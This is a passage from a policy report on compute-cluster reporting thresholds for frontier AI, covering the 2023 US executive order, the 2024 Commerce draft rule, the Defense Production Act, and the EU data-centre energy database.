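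Chinese sites often need much more power for the same computing. In October and November 2026, the log listed 118 MW of IT power for both Meta's site in Los Lunas and Envision Galaxy's in Ulanqab. Meta's site matched 134,000 H100s, well above the threshold, while Envision's matched 48,000, just below it. Alibaba's Zhangbei site has 169 MW but is counted as far below the threshold because Epoch AI assumes it uses the H20, which has only about 15% of an H100's 8-bit rate.

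A threshold in megawatts would classify these sites by power and miss the difference in what they can compute, but a threshold in operations per second is hard for outsiders to apply. In November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents after revising its list of chips. That moved the site from almost twice the threshold to just above it, although the estimate of its power hardly changed.

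### When several sites form one cluster

The order counted only machines in a single data centre, so an owner could have avoided reporting by dividing a cluster between two sites. Its wording was also unclear about places like Meta's Prometheus, which might be one data centre or several. This ambiguity would not have mattered for the sample campus, because each building has 2.5 × 10^20 operations per second and would be reportable by itself.

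The draft dropped the single-site condition, which made technical sense because developers can train one model at several sites, as Google did with its first Gemini Ultra model in 2023. Long distances make this harder, since a signal takes about half a millisecond to travel 100 km through optical fibre, but developers can reduce the effect of the delay by making the sites exchange results less often.

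Dropping the condition creates a different problem. Large cloud companies connect their data centres with private long-distance fibre that can carry far more than 300 Gbit/s. If that fibre counts as "data center networking", the draft's phrase, a company might have a single cluster that spans a continent. The authority could not work out where the machines were from one figure for the cluster's total computing power. If long-distance fibre doesn't count, dropping the condition changes little.

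Two Microsoft sites illustrate the difference. In Epoch AI's data, SAT14, in San Antonio, has the computing power of about 45,000 H100s, 11% below the threshold, while SAT40 has that of about 65,000 and is above it. If a fast enough link joined the two, the draft could cover both, but the order would cover only SAT40.

Outsiders would struggle to find out whether two sites have a fast link, since neither satellite images nor Epoch AI's site boundaries show it. A reporting form could ask owners to report each site separately and list the other sites it has fast links to. The authority could then apply the threshold to the combined capacity of the linked sites and still have a record of where each one is. To prevent owners from avoiding the threshold by splitting clusters into small unlinked pieces, it could also set a threshold for all the AI chips that one company owns.

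The order's rules for cloud companies had a similar gap. The companies were to report foreign customers who trained potentially dangerous models, but the interim test covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and were trained on a cluster above the threshold. A customer could have avoided being reported by splitting a job that large across several smaller, separate clusters.

### How many clusters exceed the threshold

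When Commerce published the draft, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. It did not estimate the number of clusters. Epoch AI's site-by-site data from June 2026 make a rough count possible, at 50,500 H100-equivalents or more per site:

| Date | Sites above 10^20 operations per second |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 5 |
| End of 2025 | 20 |
| End of May 2026 | 31 |

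The count leaves out Alibaba Zhangbei, which was above the threshold in the June data but below it after a later revision. The figure for 2024 is probably too low, because the database omits most data centres that opened before that year. A count for December 2026 would be higher than 31. Epoch AI has since added at least five sites above the threshold, including Meta's in Los Lunas and Aiken, and 76 of the 96 sites that it covered on 18 November were operating, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026).

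These are counts of sites, and a site can contain more than one cluster. They also miss many of the smallest reportable clusters. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the database generally includes US sites only if they will have roughly 100 MW of IT power when complete, but a cluster of B200s needs only 42 MW to reach the threshold. A reporting duty would add the most to outsiders' knowledge of clusters between those two sizes.

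The number of companies has grown much more slowly than the number of sites. Eight named owners account for 29 of the 31 sites, and the other two sites have no owner listed in the data. Google alone has 12. Even with dozens of clusters above the threshold, an authority would deal with only a handful of large companies.

### The debate over compute thresholds

The main objection to compute thresholds is that computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with less of it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, provided strong evidence for this in early December 2026. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he wrote on X that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that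 people often overestimate the figure.

The order and the draft both used 10^26 operations as the general threshold for reporting a training run. That threshold alone would not have covered most of the year's Claude models. But under the draft, a company that reported one large run would also have had to answer questions about all its work on models that posed serious security risks. If Anthropic had reported one Claude model above 10^26, it could therefore have faced questions about the smaller ones.

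*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic's figures were very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish better training methods, on the grounds that every cluster large enough to use them dangerously would be under supervision. That reasoning fails if a small cluster is enough. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its models and is consistent with Mythos and Fable having taken more than 10^26 operations.

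A trigger based on hardware is more reliable than one based on training runs, because a cluster remains reportable however small each run is. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, has the computing power of 818,000 H100s, or 16 times the threshold. But Anthropic rents it, so Amazon would report it, and the order required only a cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The report could therefore have omitted Anthropic. When a developer builds its own cluster, the owner's name is usually enough to identify the developer.

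Better training methods also weaken a hardware threshold. At 34% of its peak, a cluster exactly on the threshold would take 34 days to perform 10^26 operations. If better methods halved the operations needed, a developer could use half the cluster for the same 34 days. Nobody would have to report that smaller cluster, which would have about 10,000 B200s and 21 MW of IT power. The threshold would still cover the largest clusters, but a leading model could be trained on a smaller one.

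The threshold will miss more dangerous models as methods improve, which is a serious failure if its purpose is to identify all of them. It works much better for deciding which companies an authority should question, because a leading developer needs hardware for experiments and for serving users as well as for its final training runs. That purpose is more realistic, and it is the only one of the two that the order's short list of facts about each cluster could have served.

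OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits tied more directly to models, based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. Each developer would promise not to pass a given limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining loss reflects improvements in training methods that a count of operations misses. But it does not reflect the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). It also cannot be observed from outside the company, whereas inspectors can count chips and satellites can photograph the machinery that cools them.

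### Keeping the threshold up to date

The order told Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly, and Commerce expected that this could limit the number of companies that had to report. A first update could settle how the threshold treats number formats. The simplest way would be to specify 8-bit operations without sparsity. Another would be to multiply each chip's rate by the number of bits, as US export controls on chips already do. An H100 would then have the same score in 8-bit and 16-bit formats, because its rate halves when the number of bits doubles. The equivalent threshold under this method would be 8 × 10^20.

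A higher threshold would cover far fewer clusters. At the end of May 2026, 31 sites in Epoch AI's data were above 10^20 operations per second, nine were above 5 × 10^20 and four were above 10^21. Raising the threshold fivefold would have removed 22 sites but only two of the eight named owners (CoreWeave and Fluidstack). An authority short of staff could therefore make that increase and still receive reports from most of the largest companies, though on fewer of their sites.

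Raising the threshold automatically would be riskier. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's total AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and the record for a single site has grown nearly as fast. If the threshold had doubled every seven months from the date of the draft, it would have reached 1.1 × 10^21 by October 2026, when the first two buildings of the sample campus open with less than half that. By July 2027 it would be 2.8 × 10^21, still above the finished campus's 2 × 10^21, so one of the largest AI clusters in the world would never have to report.

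Such an increase assumes that only the biggest clusters matter, whatever their absolute size. Anthropic's figures suggest that absolute size matters, since a cluster of a given size can train a better model each year. That is a reason to keep the threshold at 10^20, or even to lower it. But lowering it would add smaller sites, which are the hardest for outsiders to find. At 10^19, a cluster of B200s would need only about 4 MW of IT power, and an authority would have few independent ways to detect an unreported one.

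## Collecting reports from cluster owners: the US rule and its rescission

A reporting threshold has no effect until an authority collects the reports. Before the rescission, the US government had only surveyed AI companies once and drafted a procedure for regular reports. The draft procedure is worth studying for its timetable and its omissions.

### The order, the survey and the draft

The White House order of 30 October 2023 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster above the threshold had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A company that built such a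 cluster to train these models had both duties.

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing these models or planning to. A company that owned a large cluster and rented all of it out might not have received the survey, even though the order covered such companies. The survey was less likely to miss a self-built cluster, because the owner is also a developer.

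The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that ran the survey, called it a "pilot survey" in its announcement *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Commerce did not disclose in that announcement or in the draft rule that followed how many companies had answered or whether any had declared a cluster.

The draft rule of 11 September 2024 would have replaced the single survey with quarterly reports. Its legal text covered any "U.S. person" with a large enough cluster, a term that included citizens, permanent residents, anyone living in the country, and organisations formed under US law, along with their foreign branches. The Bureau presented the rule more narrowly, as a duty for leading AI developers and cloud providers.

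The draft also covered clusters outside the United States. An American company would have had to report a cluster in Norway that it owned directly or through a branch. But the definition did not mention subsidiaries formed under foreign law, so the company might have avoided reporting by having a Norwegian subsidiary own the cluster.

### How the procedure would have worked

Under the draft rule in the Federal Register, an owner would email Commerce each quarter to report its "applicable activities", meaning training runs and the acquisition or development of clusters above the draft's thresholds. The report would cover current activities and those planned for the next six months. Commerce would then reply with questions.

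| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of current and planned activities | Owner | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Questions | Commerce | None |
| Answers | Owner | 30 days after receiving the questions |
| Correction of an incomplete notice or answer | Owner | 14 days after Commerce points out the gap |
| Clarification of an answer | Owner | 7 days, or longer if Commerce agrees |
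| Statement that there is nothing to report | Owner | Every quarter, for seven quarters after the last activity |

Commerce set no deadline for sending its own questions, so a shortage of staff could have delayed the process. The quarterly schedule suits how fast clusters grow. From a notice covering the next six months, Commerce would have learned of an expansion as steep as that of Meta's Prometheus before it happened.

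The last step is flawed because the draft's introduction and its legal text describe it differently. In the introduction, an owner confirms that there are no "additions, updates, or changes" to its last report, but in the legal text it confirms only that it has no large training runs or new clusters. Under the legal text, an owner that stopped training large models and rented its finished cluster to another developer could have filed "nothing to report" for seven quarters and then stopped filing, while Commerce's records still listed the wrong user.

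Commerce estimated that the reports would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies reported, the top of Commerce's estimate, each would spend about 330 hours a year, or roughly two weeks of one person's work per quarter. This is a trivial amount of work for the owner of a cluster worth more than a billion dollars.

The low end of the estimate was zero companies, which is surprising from an agency that had surveyed the industry less than eight months earlier. Zero was plausible for models, since Commerce believed that "all or virtually all" models then in use were below the training threshold. But it was probably too low for clusters, because Epoch AI's data show five sites above the cluster threshold by the end of 2024.

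### The questions Commerce planned to ask

The draft lists four topics that Commerce's questions had to address:

1. Activities related to training or producing dual-use foundation models, and the physical and cyber security of the training process.
2. Who owns and possesses the models' weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), and how the company protects them.
3. The results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things, and what the company has done in response.
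4. Other information about the safety and reliability of these models, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns.

The first three topics concern models, and so does most of the fourth. The order specifically required reporting of a cluster's location and computing power, but the draft mentions them only in its introduction, where Commerce summarised the order. Commerce left these most basic facts about a cluster to a questionnaire it had not yet written, which could ask about more than the four topics.

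The table compares the order and the draft on the six questions an overseer would ask about a self-built cluster.

| Question | Order, 2023 | Draft rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Where is it? | Location required | Left to the questionnaire |
| Who owns it, and who uses it? | Owner identified by the report; user not required | Owner identified by the notice; user left to the questionnaire |
| How much computing power does it have? | Total required, with no number format | Only that it exceeds the threshold |
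| When does it start? | Not required | Only whether it falls within the next six months |
| Does it train models or serve users? | Training plans required, but not plans for serving | Training plans required, but not plans for serving |
| How well is it secured? | Protection of training and model weights | Protection of training and model weights |

The draft is weakest on location and computing power, which outsiders can estimate, and stronger on security, which they can hardly judge. For a self-built cluster, physically protecting the training process largely means protecting the building, so an answer to the first topic would have covered much of what an overseer needs to know.

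An agency has good reason to keep some questions out of a regulation, because chips and training methods change quickly and a questionnaire can be revised much faster than a rule. But any useful report will need an address, an opening date, and the number and type of chips, however the technology changes. The regulation could require those facts and leave the rest to a questionnaire. A later official then couldn't drop the required facts without notice.

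### What the sample campus would have reported

The table shows the first notice that would have covered the opening of each pair of buildings if the draft had taken effect before 2026 and the sample campus were in the United States.

| Notice due | Covers plans until | Buildings newly covered | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2026 | 15 October 2026 | 1 and 2 | 1 October 2026 |
| 15 July 2026 | 15 January 2027 | 3 and 4 | 1 January 2027 |
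| 15 October 2026 | 15 April 2027 | 5 and 6 | 1 April 2027 |
| 15 January 2027 | 15 July 2027 | 7 and 8 | 1 July 2027 |

Commerce would have heard about each pair of buildings five and a half months before the pair opened. If it had sent its questions on the day of the April notice, then asked for one correction and one clarification, each as soon as the previous answer arrived, it would have had complete answers by 5 June 2026. An outsider could not have counted the cooling units on the first two buildings until early July.

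The April notice covers the October opening only under the legal text, where the six months run from the date of the notice. In the draft's introduction, they run from the end of the quarter, 31 March. The notice would then cover plans until 30 September and miss the first two buildings by one day. The legal text would probably prevail, because it includes an example of a notice due on 15 April that covers plans until 15 October.

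The draft does not define "developing" a cluster, and a broader reading would have required a notice much earlier. If the term includes construction, the developer should have mentioned the campus on 15 October 2025, because it planned to break ground the following January. Commerce would then have received the notice before a satellite could photograph any cleared land. If the term covers only installing and connecting the machines, the developer could have waited until April. The draft could have removed the doubt by naming an event that triggers the notice, such as the start of construction or the order for the chips.

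Because of the six-month limit, the developer could have described only the first two buildings to Commerce in April 2026, although it already planned all eight. Unless Commerce had asked for the full plan in its questions, it would have learned about the last two buildings in January 2027. By then, an analyst with the local permits might have known about them for a year.

### Powers under the Defense Production Act

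Commerce based the draft on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president steer American industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the government to collect information for that purpose "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The government can require reports and records, take sworn testimony, and inspect a person's books, premises or property. The section specifically permits studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

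The draft used only a small part of these powers. It provided for emails and written answers but not inspections, although section 705 would have allowed Commerce to send someone to count racks at the sample campus.

The Act's maximum fine for refusing to provide information is $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), although the Act also allows up to a year in prison. The fine is negligible for a company that spends over a billion dollars on a cluster. The prison term matters more because it falls on individual managers, but a prosecutor would have to prove that they broke the rule wilfully.

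### Was the law being stretched?

Critics of the Act object that presidents use a law about defence supplies for purposes that have little to do with defence. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Act a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" that relies on an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". Grabow objects to subsidies under presidents of both parties. The Biden administration used the Act to invest in clean energy, and in April 2026 the Trump administration used it to increase the supply of natural gas.

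The same objection applies to the AI rule. The Act's definition of national defence covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, critical infrastructure and directly related activities. The work of a chatbot company that sells nothing to the armed forces doesn't obviously fit any of these categories. Much of what Commerce wanted, such as tests of whether a model could copy itself, looks more like product safety regulation than a survey of military suppliers.

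Commerce replied that defence manufacturers already depend on AI. They use it to make aircraft more manoeuvrable and missile launchers more accurate, to clean up intercepted signals, and to respond to cyberattacks. Commerce argued that the government therefore needed to know how many American companies were developing the most capable models or had the hardware to do so. It needed the safety tests because the armed forces cannot rely on a model that behaves unpredictably, and the security details because an enemy could disable or manipulate a poorly protected one. Commerce also wanted to prepare for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons.

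This reply is more convincing for clusters than for models. A large cluster is industrial capacity in much the same sense as a shipyard, and surveying who owns such capacity, where it is and how much it can do is an ordinary industry study. Commerce conducts these studies regularly. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement that the same bureau would survey about 500 manufacturing entities about additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). Years of quarterly reports are more demanding than a single survey, but section 705 allows the government to "require such reports" without limiting how often.

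A rule that covered only clusters would therefore have been easier to defend in court than the one Commerce drafted. The rescission came before any court had to decide the question.

### The rescission and what remained

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Public comments on the draft rule had closed 101 days earlier. Three days after the revocation, he ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of promoting American dominance in AI. Commerce never finalised the draft, so cluster owners have no duty to report under it.

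There appears to be no public account of what Commerce did with the answers to its 2024 survey. Section 705 generally keeps such answers confidential, and revoking the order did not change that. Even if the government still has the answers, they would be little help in overseeing clusters now, because most sites above the threshold in Epoch AI's data reached it after 2024.

Commerce also kept the legal power to collect reports on clusters, although revoking the AI order cancelled the instruction to do so. Executive Order 13603, which the draft also cites, had delegated that power to Commerce under section 705 of the Defense Production Act years before the AI order. Commerce could send cluster owners a new survey without any new law, provided the Defense Production Act remained in force.

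That condition is less secure than it sounds, because most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in October and November 2025. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records that Congress then extended them to 30 January 2026, and it lists four provisions that do not expire, which do not include section 705. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that the December 2025 defence act moved the date to 30 September 2026.

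The latest extension, set out in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), is even shorter and moves the expiry date to 11 December 2026. It is part of a stopgap spending law that the Senate passed 90 to 6 and the House passed 370 to 48, and that took effect when the president signed it on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

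Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950, so another renewal is likely, but even a short lapse can disrupt quarterly reporting. If the draft had been in force, the notice due on 15 October 2025 would have fallen during the most recent lapse. Under a broad reading of "developing", that notice would have been the first required to mention the sample campus, but an owner could have argued that it owed nothing that quarter. The notice due on 15 January 2027, the first to cover the last two buildings, would be at similar risk if Congress let the Act expire in December.

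A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the expiring powers to 30 September 2031. Under the bill, the president could make companies give priority to government contracts only in declared emergencies. But the bill would keep the power to collect information, and the maximum fine for refusing to provide it would rise to $100,000. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, which suggests that concern about overuse of the DPA does not extend to its surveys. By mid-August, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

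### Would any later law bring back cluster reports?

Recent AI laws focus on models. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act apply to companies that develop very large models, whether they own or rent the hardware. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a summary of newer federal proposals by the law firm King & Spalding, describes a bill that would create a public registry of frontier models, but not of the clusters that train them. Developers would also have to give the National Security Agency access for testing. Those that refused could be fined at least $100,000 a day, which is enough to influence a big company.

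Most bills on data centres concern energy and water. The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Senator Warner, would require operators to report their electricity and water use. It would also exclude AI data centres from bonus depreciation, a tax break that lets companies deduct the cost of new equipment sooner. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act* (2026) would have a Commerce official survey data centres' resource use. In Michigan, MichiganVotes' *2026 House Bill 6265* (2026) describes a proposal to require annual reports on water and electricity, including the share from renewable sources, and to penalise companies that do not comply.

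These bills would cover the owner of a self-built cluster, since they apply to whoever operates the building, whether or not it has cloud customers. But they focus on the resources a site consumes, so a company could report its electricity use accurately for years without stating how many accelerators it had or what it used them for.

The proposal closest to the old cluster duty is FastDemocracy's *HR 8488* (2026), a House bill from April 2026. It would require developers of AI-focused data centres to disclose "certain information" before developing them. "Developers" here means the companies that build the sites. For a self-built cluster, that may be the AI company itself or a contractor. The report could reach an authority earlier than the six-month notice in the Commerce draft. Its value for overseeing AI would depend on whether "certain information" included the planned chips, and whether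 the owner had to update the report when those plans changed. The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on the day it was introduced.

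## Using energy reports: the EU data-centre database

EU law already requires each data centre to report its energy and water use, as several of the US bills propose. Lawmakers wrote the requirement to save energy, not to oversee AI. But it applies to data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, so it covers any cluster large enough to train a leading model, including those with no cloud customers.

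### From the directive to the database

The reporting duty comes from the Energy Efficiency Directive of September 2023. Article 12 requires member states to make data-centre owners and operators publish information about their sites, but exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection. It also requires the Commission to build a European database. Articles 12 and 33(3) also require the Commission to take further steps towards a more sustainable industry, according to a draft of its rating scheme (European Commission, 2026).

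The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) required operators to report on 2023 by 15 September 2024 and, from 2025, requires them to report on the previous calendar year by 15 May each year. They use a national reporting scheme if their country has one, and otherwise enter the figures directly in the European database. The Commission can see every report and each member state can see those from its own territory, but the public sees only totals and averages because the regulation makes each site's figures confidential.

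An AI developer normally operates the clusters it builds, but it may also put machines in other companies' buildings, as Meta did for part of Prometheus. In the EU, each landlord would probably report its building as a "colocation" data centre, where customers install their own machines. The report would name the landlord and not the developer, because the regulation has no field for customers and lets landlords collect their customers' figures anonymously. An authority could therefore have a report on every building in a cluster without knowing that the buildings belonged together.

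### Which fields help an AI overseer

The regulation lists about 30 items for each data centre. The table sorts them by how much an authority could learn from them about a self-built cluster.

| Item | Use to an AI overseer |
|---|---|
| Names and contact details of owner and operator | High: usually identifies the developer |
| Municipality | High, although there is no street address |
| Installed IT power | High: the best guide to computing power in the report |
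| Month and year of opening | High for a new site, but may not show later stages |
| Total energy use and IT energy use | Medium: shows how heavily the owner uses the machines |
| Type of data centre | Medium: may show whether the owner has customers |
| Floor area of the computer rooms | Medium: a high ratio of power to area suggests AI racks |
| Data traffic in and out | Low: a weak clue to training or serving |
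| Server capacity | Very low for GPU machines |
| Storage capacity, backup arrangements | Very low |
| Water, waste heat, refrigerants, temperatures, renewable energy | Almost none |

None of the fields covers security or asks what the machines are for.

Installed IT power is the combined nominal power of the equipment in the computer rooms. Operators that can't determine it may instead report the maximum load the building can support, but must say which figure they used. The two can differ greatly in a half-empty building. Outsiders who count cooling units can estimate only the maximum load, whereas an EU operator would normally report the power of the installed equipment.

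Even an exact power figure leaves the computing power uncertain, because the operator doesn't have to report which chips it uses. At the ratios in Epoch AI's data, 210 MW could supply about 143,000 H100s, with a peak of 2.8 × 10^20 eight-bit operations per second, or about 100,000 B200s, with a peak of 5 × 10^20. Also asking operators for the type and number of their accelerators would remove this uncertainty.

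A data centre's reported type can indicate who uses it. An "enterprise" data centre serves only its operator's needs, while customers of a "co-hosting" data centre run their work on the operator's machines. If Colossus 2 were in the EU, SpaceX might have had to change the site's type when it began selling capacity to Anthropic in May 2026, but the change would not have reached the database until May 2027. SpaceX might also have kept the old type, because under the regulation, operators report the type that matches a site's "main operation".

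Data traffic could help an overseer identify large training runs, which exchange little data with the outside world. The evidence is weak because sites report only annual totals for incoming and outgoing traffic. If a site trained models for half the year and served users for the other half, its totals would combine the two. Some operators want the Commission to drop the traffic fields as redundant. The fields are probably redundant for saving energy, but they are the only ones in the report that indicate how a cluster is used.

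### Why the server-capacity figure fails for GPUs

The regulation has a field for computing capacity, but it was designed for ordinary servers. Operators add up their servers' scores on the Server Efficiency Rating Tool (SERT), a standard set of tests for a server's main processor (CPU), memory and storage. They can use the scores that manufacturers declared under EU product rules or estimate them from a table of CPU part numbers.

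In an AI server, the CPUs mostly prepare data and pass it to the GPUs, which do nearly all the arithmetic. An estimate based on the CPU's part number would be the same for a server with eight GPUs as for one with none. The sample campus could therefore report its server capacity correctly and still look like a much less powerful site of ordinary servers.

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) acknowledges that the measure was possibly too loosely defined and missed what servers with GPUs can do. A replacement measure for AI machines could use peak 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, which an operator can calculate without running any tests.

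### How many data centres reported

The Commission's assessment is the main public evidence of how well the duty works. The consultancy EY, the Austrian Institute of Technology and the Borderstep Institute examined the first round of reports, which covered 2023, as they stood on 20 June 2025. They also surveyed operators and officials, interviewed 13 of them and held four workshops. To protect confidentiality, the Commission removed names and gave each site's location only by country, so the researchers could count the reports from each country but could not check whether a particular large data centre had reported.

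They found reports from 770 data centres, or 35% of an estimated 2,199.

| Country | Estimated data centres | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Whole EU | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

The dataset had no usable reports from Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia or Slovenia. Estonia supplied figures for three data centres, but only as ranges.

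The 35% is only a rough measure of compliance, because no member state could give the researchers a full count of its data centres. They relied mainly on Data Center Map, a commercial website where operators list their sites voluntarily, supplemented by information from industry associations and other sources. The resulting total probably includes sites below 500 kW, which most countries do not require to report, and it omits sites that nobody listed. The 770 reports also include 101 from data centres below 500 kW, partly because Germany requires reporting from 300 kW.

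Different lists give different totals. An example elsewhere in the assessment gives 529 German data centres, which would reduce Germany's share from 73% to 63%. *Data centres* (Fabbri, 2026) reports almost 2,800 data centres in the EU in August 2026, although some will have opened after 2023.

A voluntary list is especially likely to miss self-built clusters, because a developer that uses the whole site itself has no commercial reason to advertise it, unlike a company that rents out space. If the developer also failed to report, the site would be missing from both the reports and the estimated total, and the reporting rate would look higher than it was.

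Energy use gives another rough measure of coverage. The average reporter used 19.8 GWh in 2023, or about 15 TWh for all 770. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency figure of 68 TWh for all EU data centres in 2024. Measured by energy use, the first round covered a little over a fifth of the industry. Epoch AI's database, which has no legal powers, covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power in December 2026. The two percentages measure different things, but they show that a legal duty does not guarantee better coverage than open-source detection.

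### How reliable the figures were

The researchers compared related figures and looked for values outside a realistic range. They judged 76.8% of the data centres reliable. That result is hard to reconcile with their table, in which 183 data centres failed a single test but only 151 count as unreliable overall.

The test with 183 failures is the most relevant to an AI overseer. It divides a site's annual energy use by its installed power to find how many hours the site would have had to run at full load. A result above 8,760 is impossible because a year has only that many hours, and a result below 50 suggests that the site was hardly used or that one of the figures is wrong.

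The published averages also suggest errors in installed power. Data centres reported an average of 17 MW of installed IT power, but their IT equipment used only enough energy for an average constant load of about 1.8 MW. For the 17 MW average to be correct, the 55 data centres that reported more than 10 MW would need to average over 160 MW each. More likely, a few operators used the wrong unit. The median, 1.3 MW, is much less sensitive to such mistakes.

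An error of this kind could mislead an AI overseer in either direction. If the operator of a 1 MW data centre entered its power in watts, the database would show a 1,000 MW site, larger than Colossus 2 was in August 2026. An 840 MW campus whose operator entered the figure in megawatts would appear as an ordinary small data centre of 840 kW.

Some reports also lack figures. In the Netherlands, 31 of the 85 data centres that reported don't appear in any size category, and according to the assessment, many Dutch operators left out installed power. Only one Dutch data centre is listed above 10 MW, but others could be among the 31.

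### Why operators did not report

The first round of reporting began before national authorities had a way to issue the identification numbers operators needed, according to *EED reporting limps out of the gate* (2024) by Uptime Institute, a data-centre research firm. The Commission told operators not to report until they had the numbers, so it and most member states did not enforce the 2024 deadlines. Germany and the Netherlands were exceptions because they already had national laws with earlier dates.

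Enforcement may partly explain Germany's high reporting rate, but France, without enforcement, still had a higher rate than the Netherlands. Even the two countries with national laws passed their data to the Commission late, and Ireland had trouble setting up a system to collect reports.

In a workshop poll, 75% of 71 participants rated their experience of reporting as difficult or fairly difficult. Some operators had technical trouble uploading data for many sites at once. Colocation companies often couldn't see how their customers' servers performed, or had contracts that prevented them from sharing the information.

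The owner of a self-built cluster has fewer excuses for not reporting, because it owns the machines and meters and needs no customers' permission. Its main reasons not to report would be secrecy and the lack of a penalty. According to *What we've learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe*, by the campaign group Green Web Foundation, there were no known consequences for operators that failed to report, although the Commission's assessment mentions that some national schemes include penalties.

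A more basic weakness is that national authorities had no list of the companies required to report, so they could not remind or fine operators they didn't know existed. An authority could reduce this problem by starting with the sites that outsiders have already found.

### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) describes the second round of reporting, which covered 2024, as compromised by confidentiality concerns. The Netherlands published its data from that round first and more openly than any other member state, which exposed persistent errors.

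Reports for the third round, which covers 2025, were due on 15 May 2026, and there appears to be no published analysis of them yet. The data should be better than in the first two rounds because operators can no longer use the exemptions that the regulation initially allowed. In the first round, operators could omit energy use if they could not measure it, and in the first two rounds, colocation companies could report server and storage capacity for only part of a building. The European Commission also lists a user manual and a reporting guide dated September 2025, after the second deadline and well before the third.

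### How few frontier clusters are in the EU

The database has barely been tested on frontier AI clusters. There is no public count of EU clusters above 10^20 operations per second, but the number must be small. Only 55 reporters had more than 10 MW of IT power in 2023, including 22 in Germany and 16 in France, and many of those were probably ordinary cloud or colocation sites. At the time, a cluster of H100s would have needed about 74 MW to reach the threshold in 8-bit format. The largest public size category is "more than 10 MW", so it is impossible to tell from the categories how many of the 55 were that large.

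The best-known frontier sites, such as Colossus 2, Prometheus and Abilene, are all in the United States, and CoreWeave's site in Norway is also outside the EU. This could change as Europe builds more data centres. *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that EU capacity is expected to grow from 12 GW in 2025 to 28 GW by 2030.

If the sample campus were in the EU today, its 840 MW of IT power would equal about 7% of the EU's total 2025 capacity. The authority could hardly overlook such a large figure in the database if the operator reported it in the right unit.

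### When the sample campus would appear

The timing of the reports is a serious weakness for oversight. The first two buildings of the campus open on 1 October 2026, so the operator's first report is due on 15 May 2027 and covers only the last three months of 2026. The report shows 210 MW, but by the deadline six buildings are running with 630 MW.

The next report covers 2027, when the campus has 420 MW for one quarter, 630 MW for another and 840 MW for the last two. The regulation requires a weighted average if installed power changes during the year, so the operator declares about 683 MW, although the campus has had 840 MW since July.

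| Report due | Period covered | IT power if the campus reports as one site | Total if each building reports separately | IT power running on the due date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2027 | October to December 2026 | 210 MW | 210 MW | 630 MW |
| 15 May 2028 | 2027 | about 683 MW | 840 MW | 840 MW |
| 15 May 2029 | 2028 | 840 MW | 840 MW | 840 MW |

The result depends on whether the operator treats the campus as one data centre or eight. The regulation allows a single data centre to consist of a "group of structures", but it requires separate reports for each data centre on a campus and doesn't explain how to tell these cases apart. If a building opens partway through the year, its first report covers only the period when it was running, so separate reports would show the full 105 MW for each of the eight buildings in its first report. They would also show the month each building opened,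 while a single report would show only October 2026.

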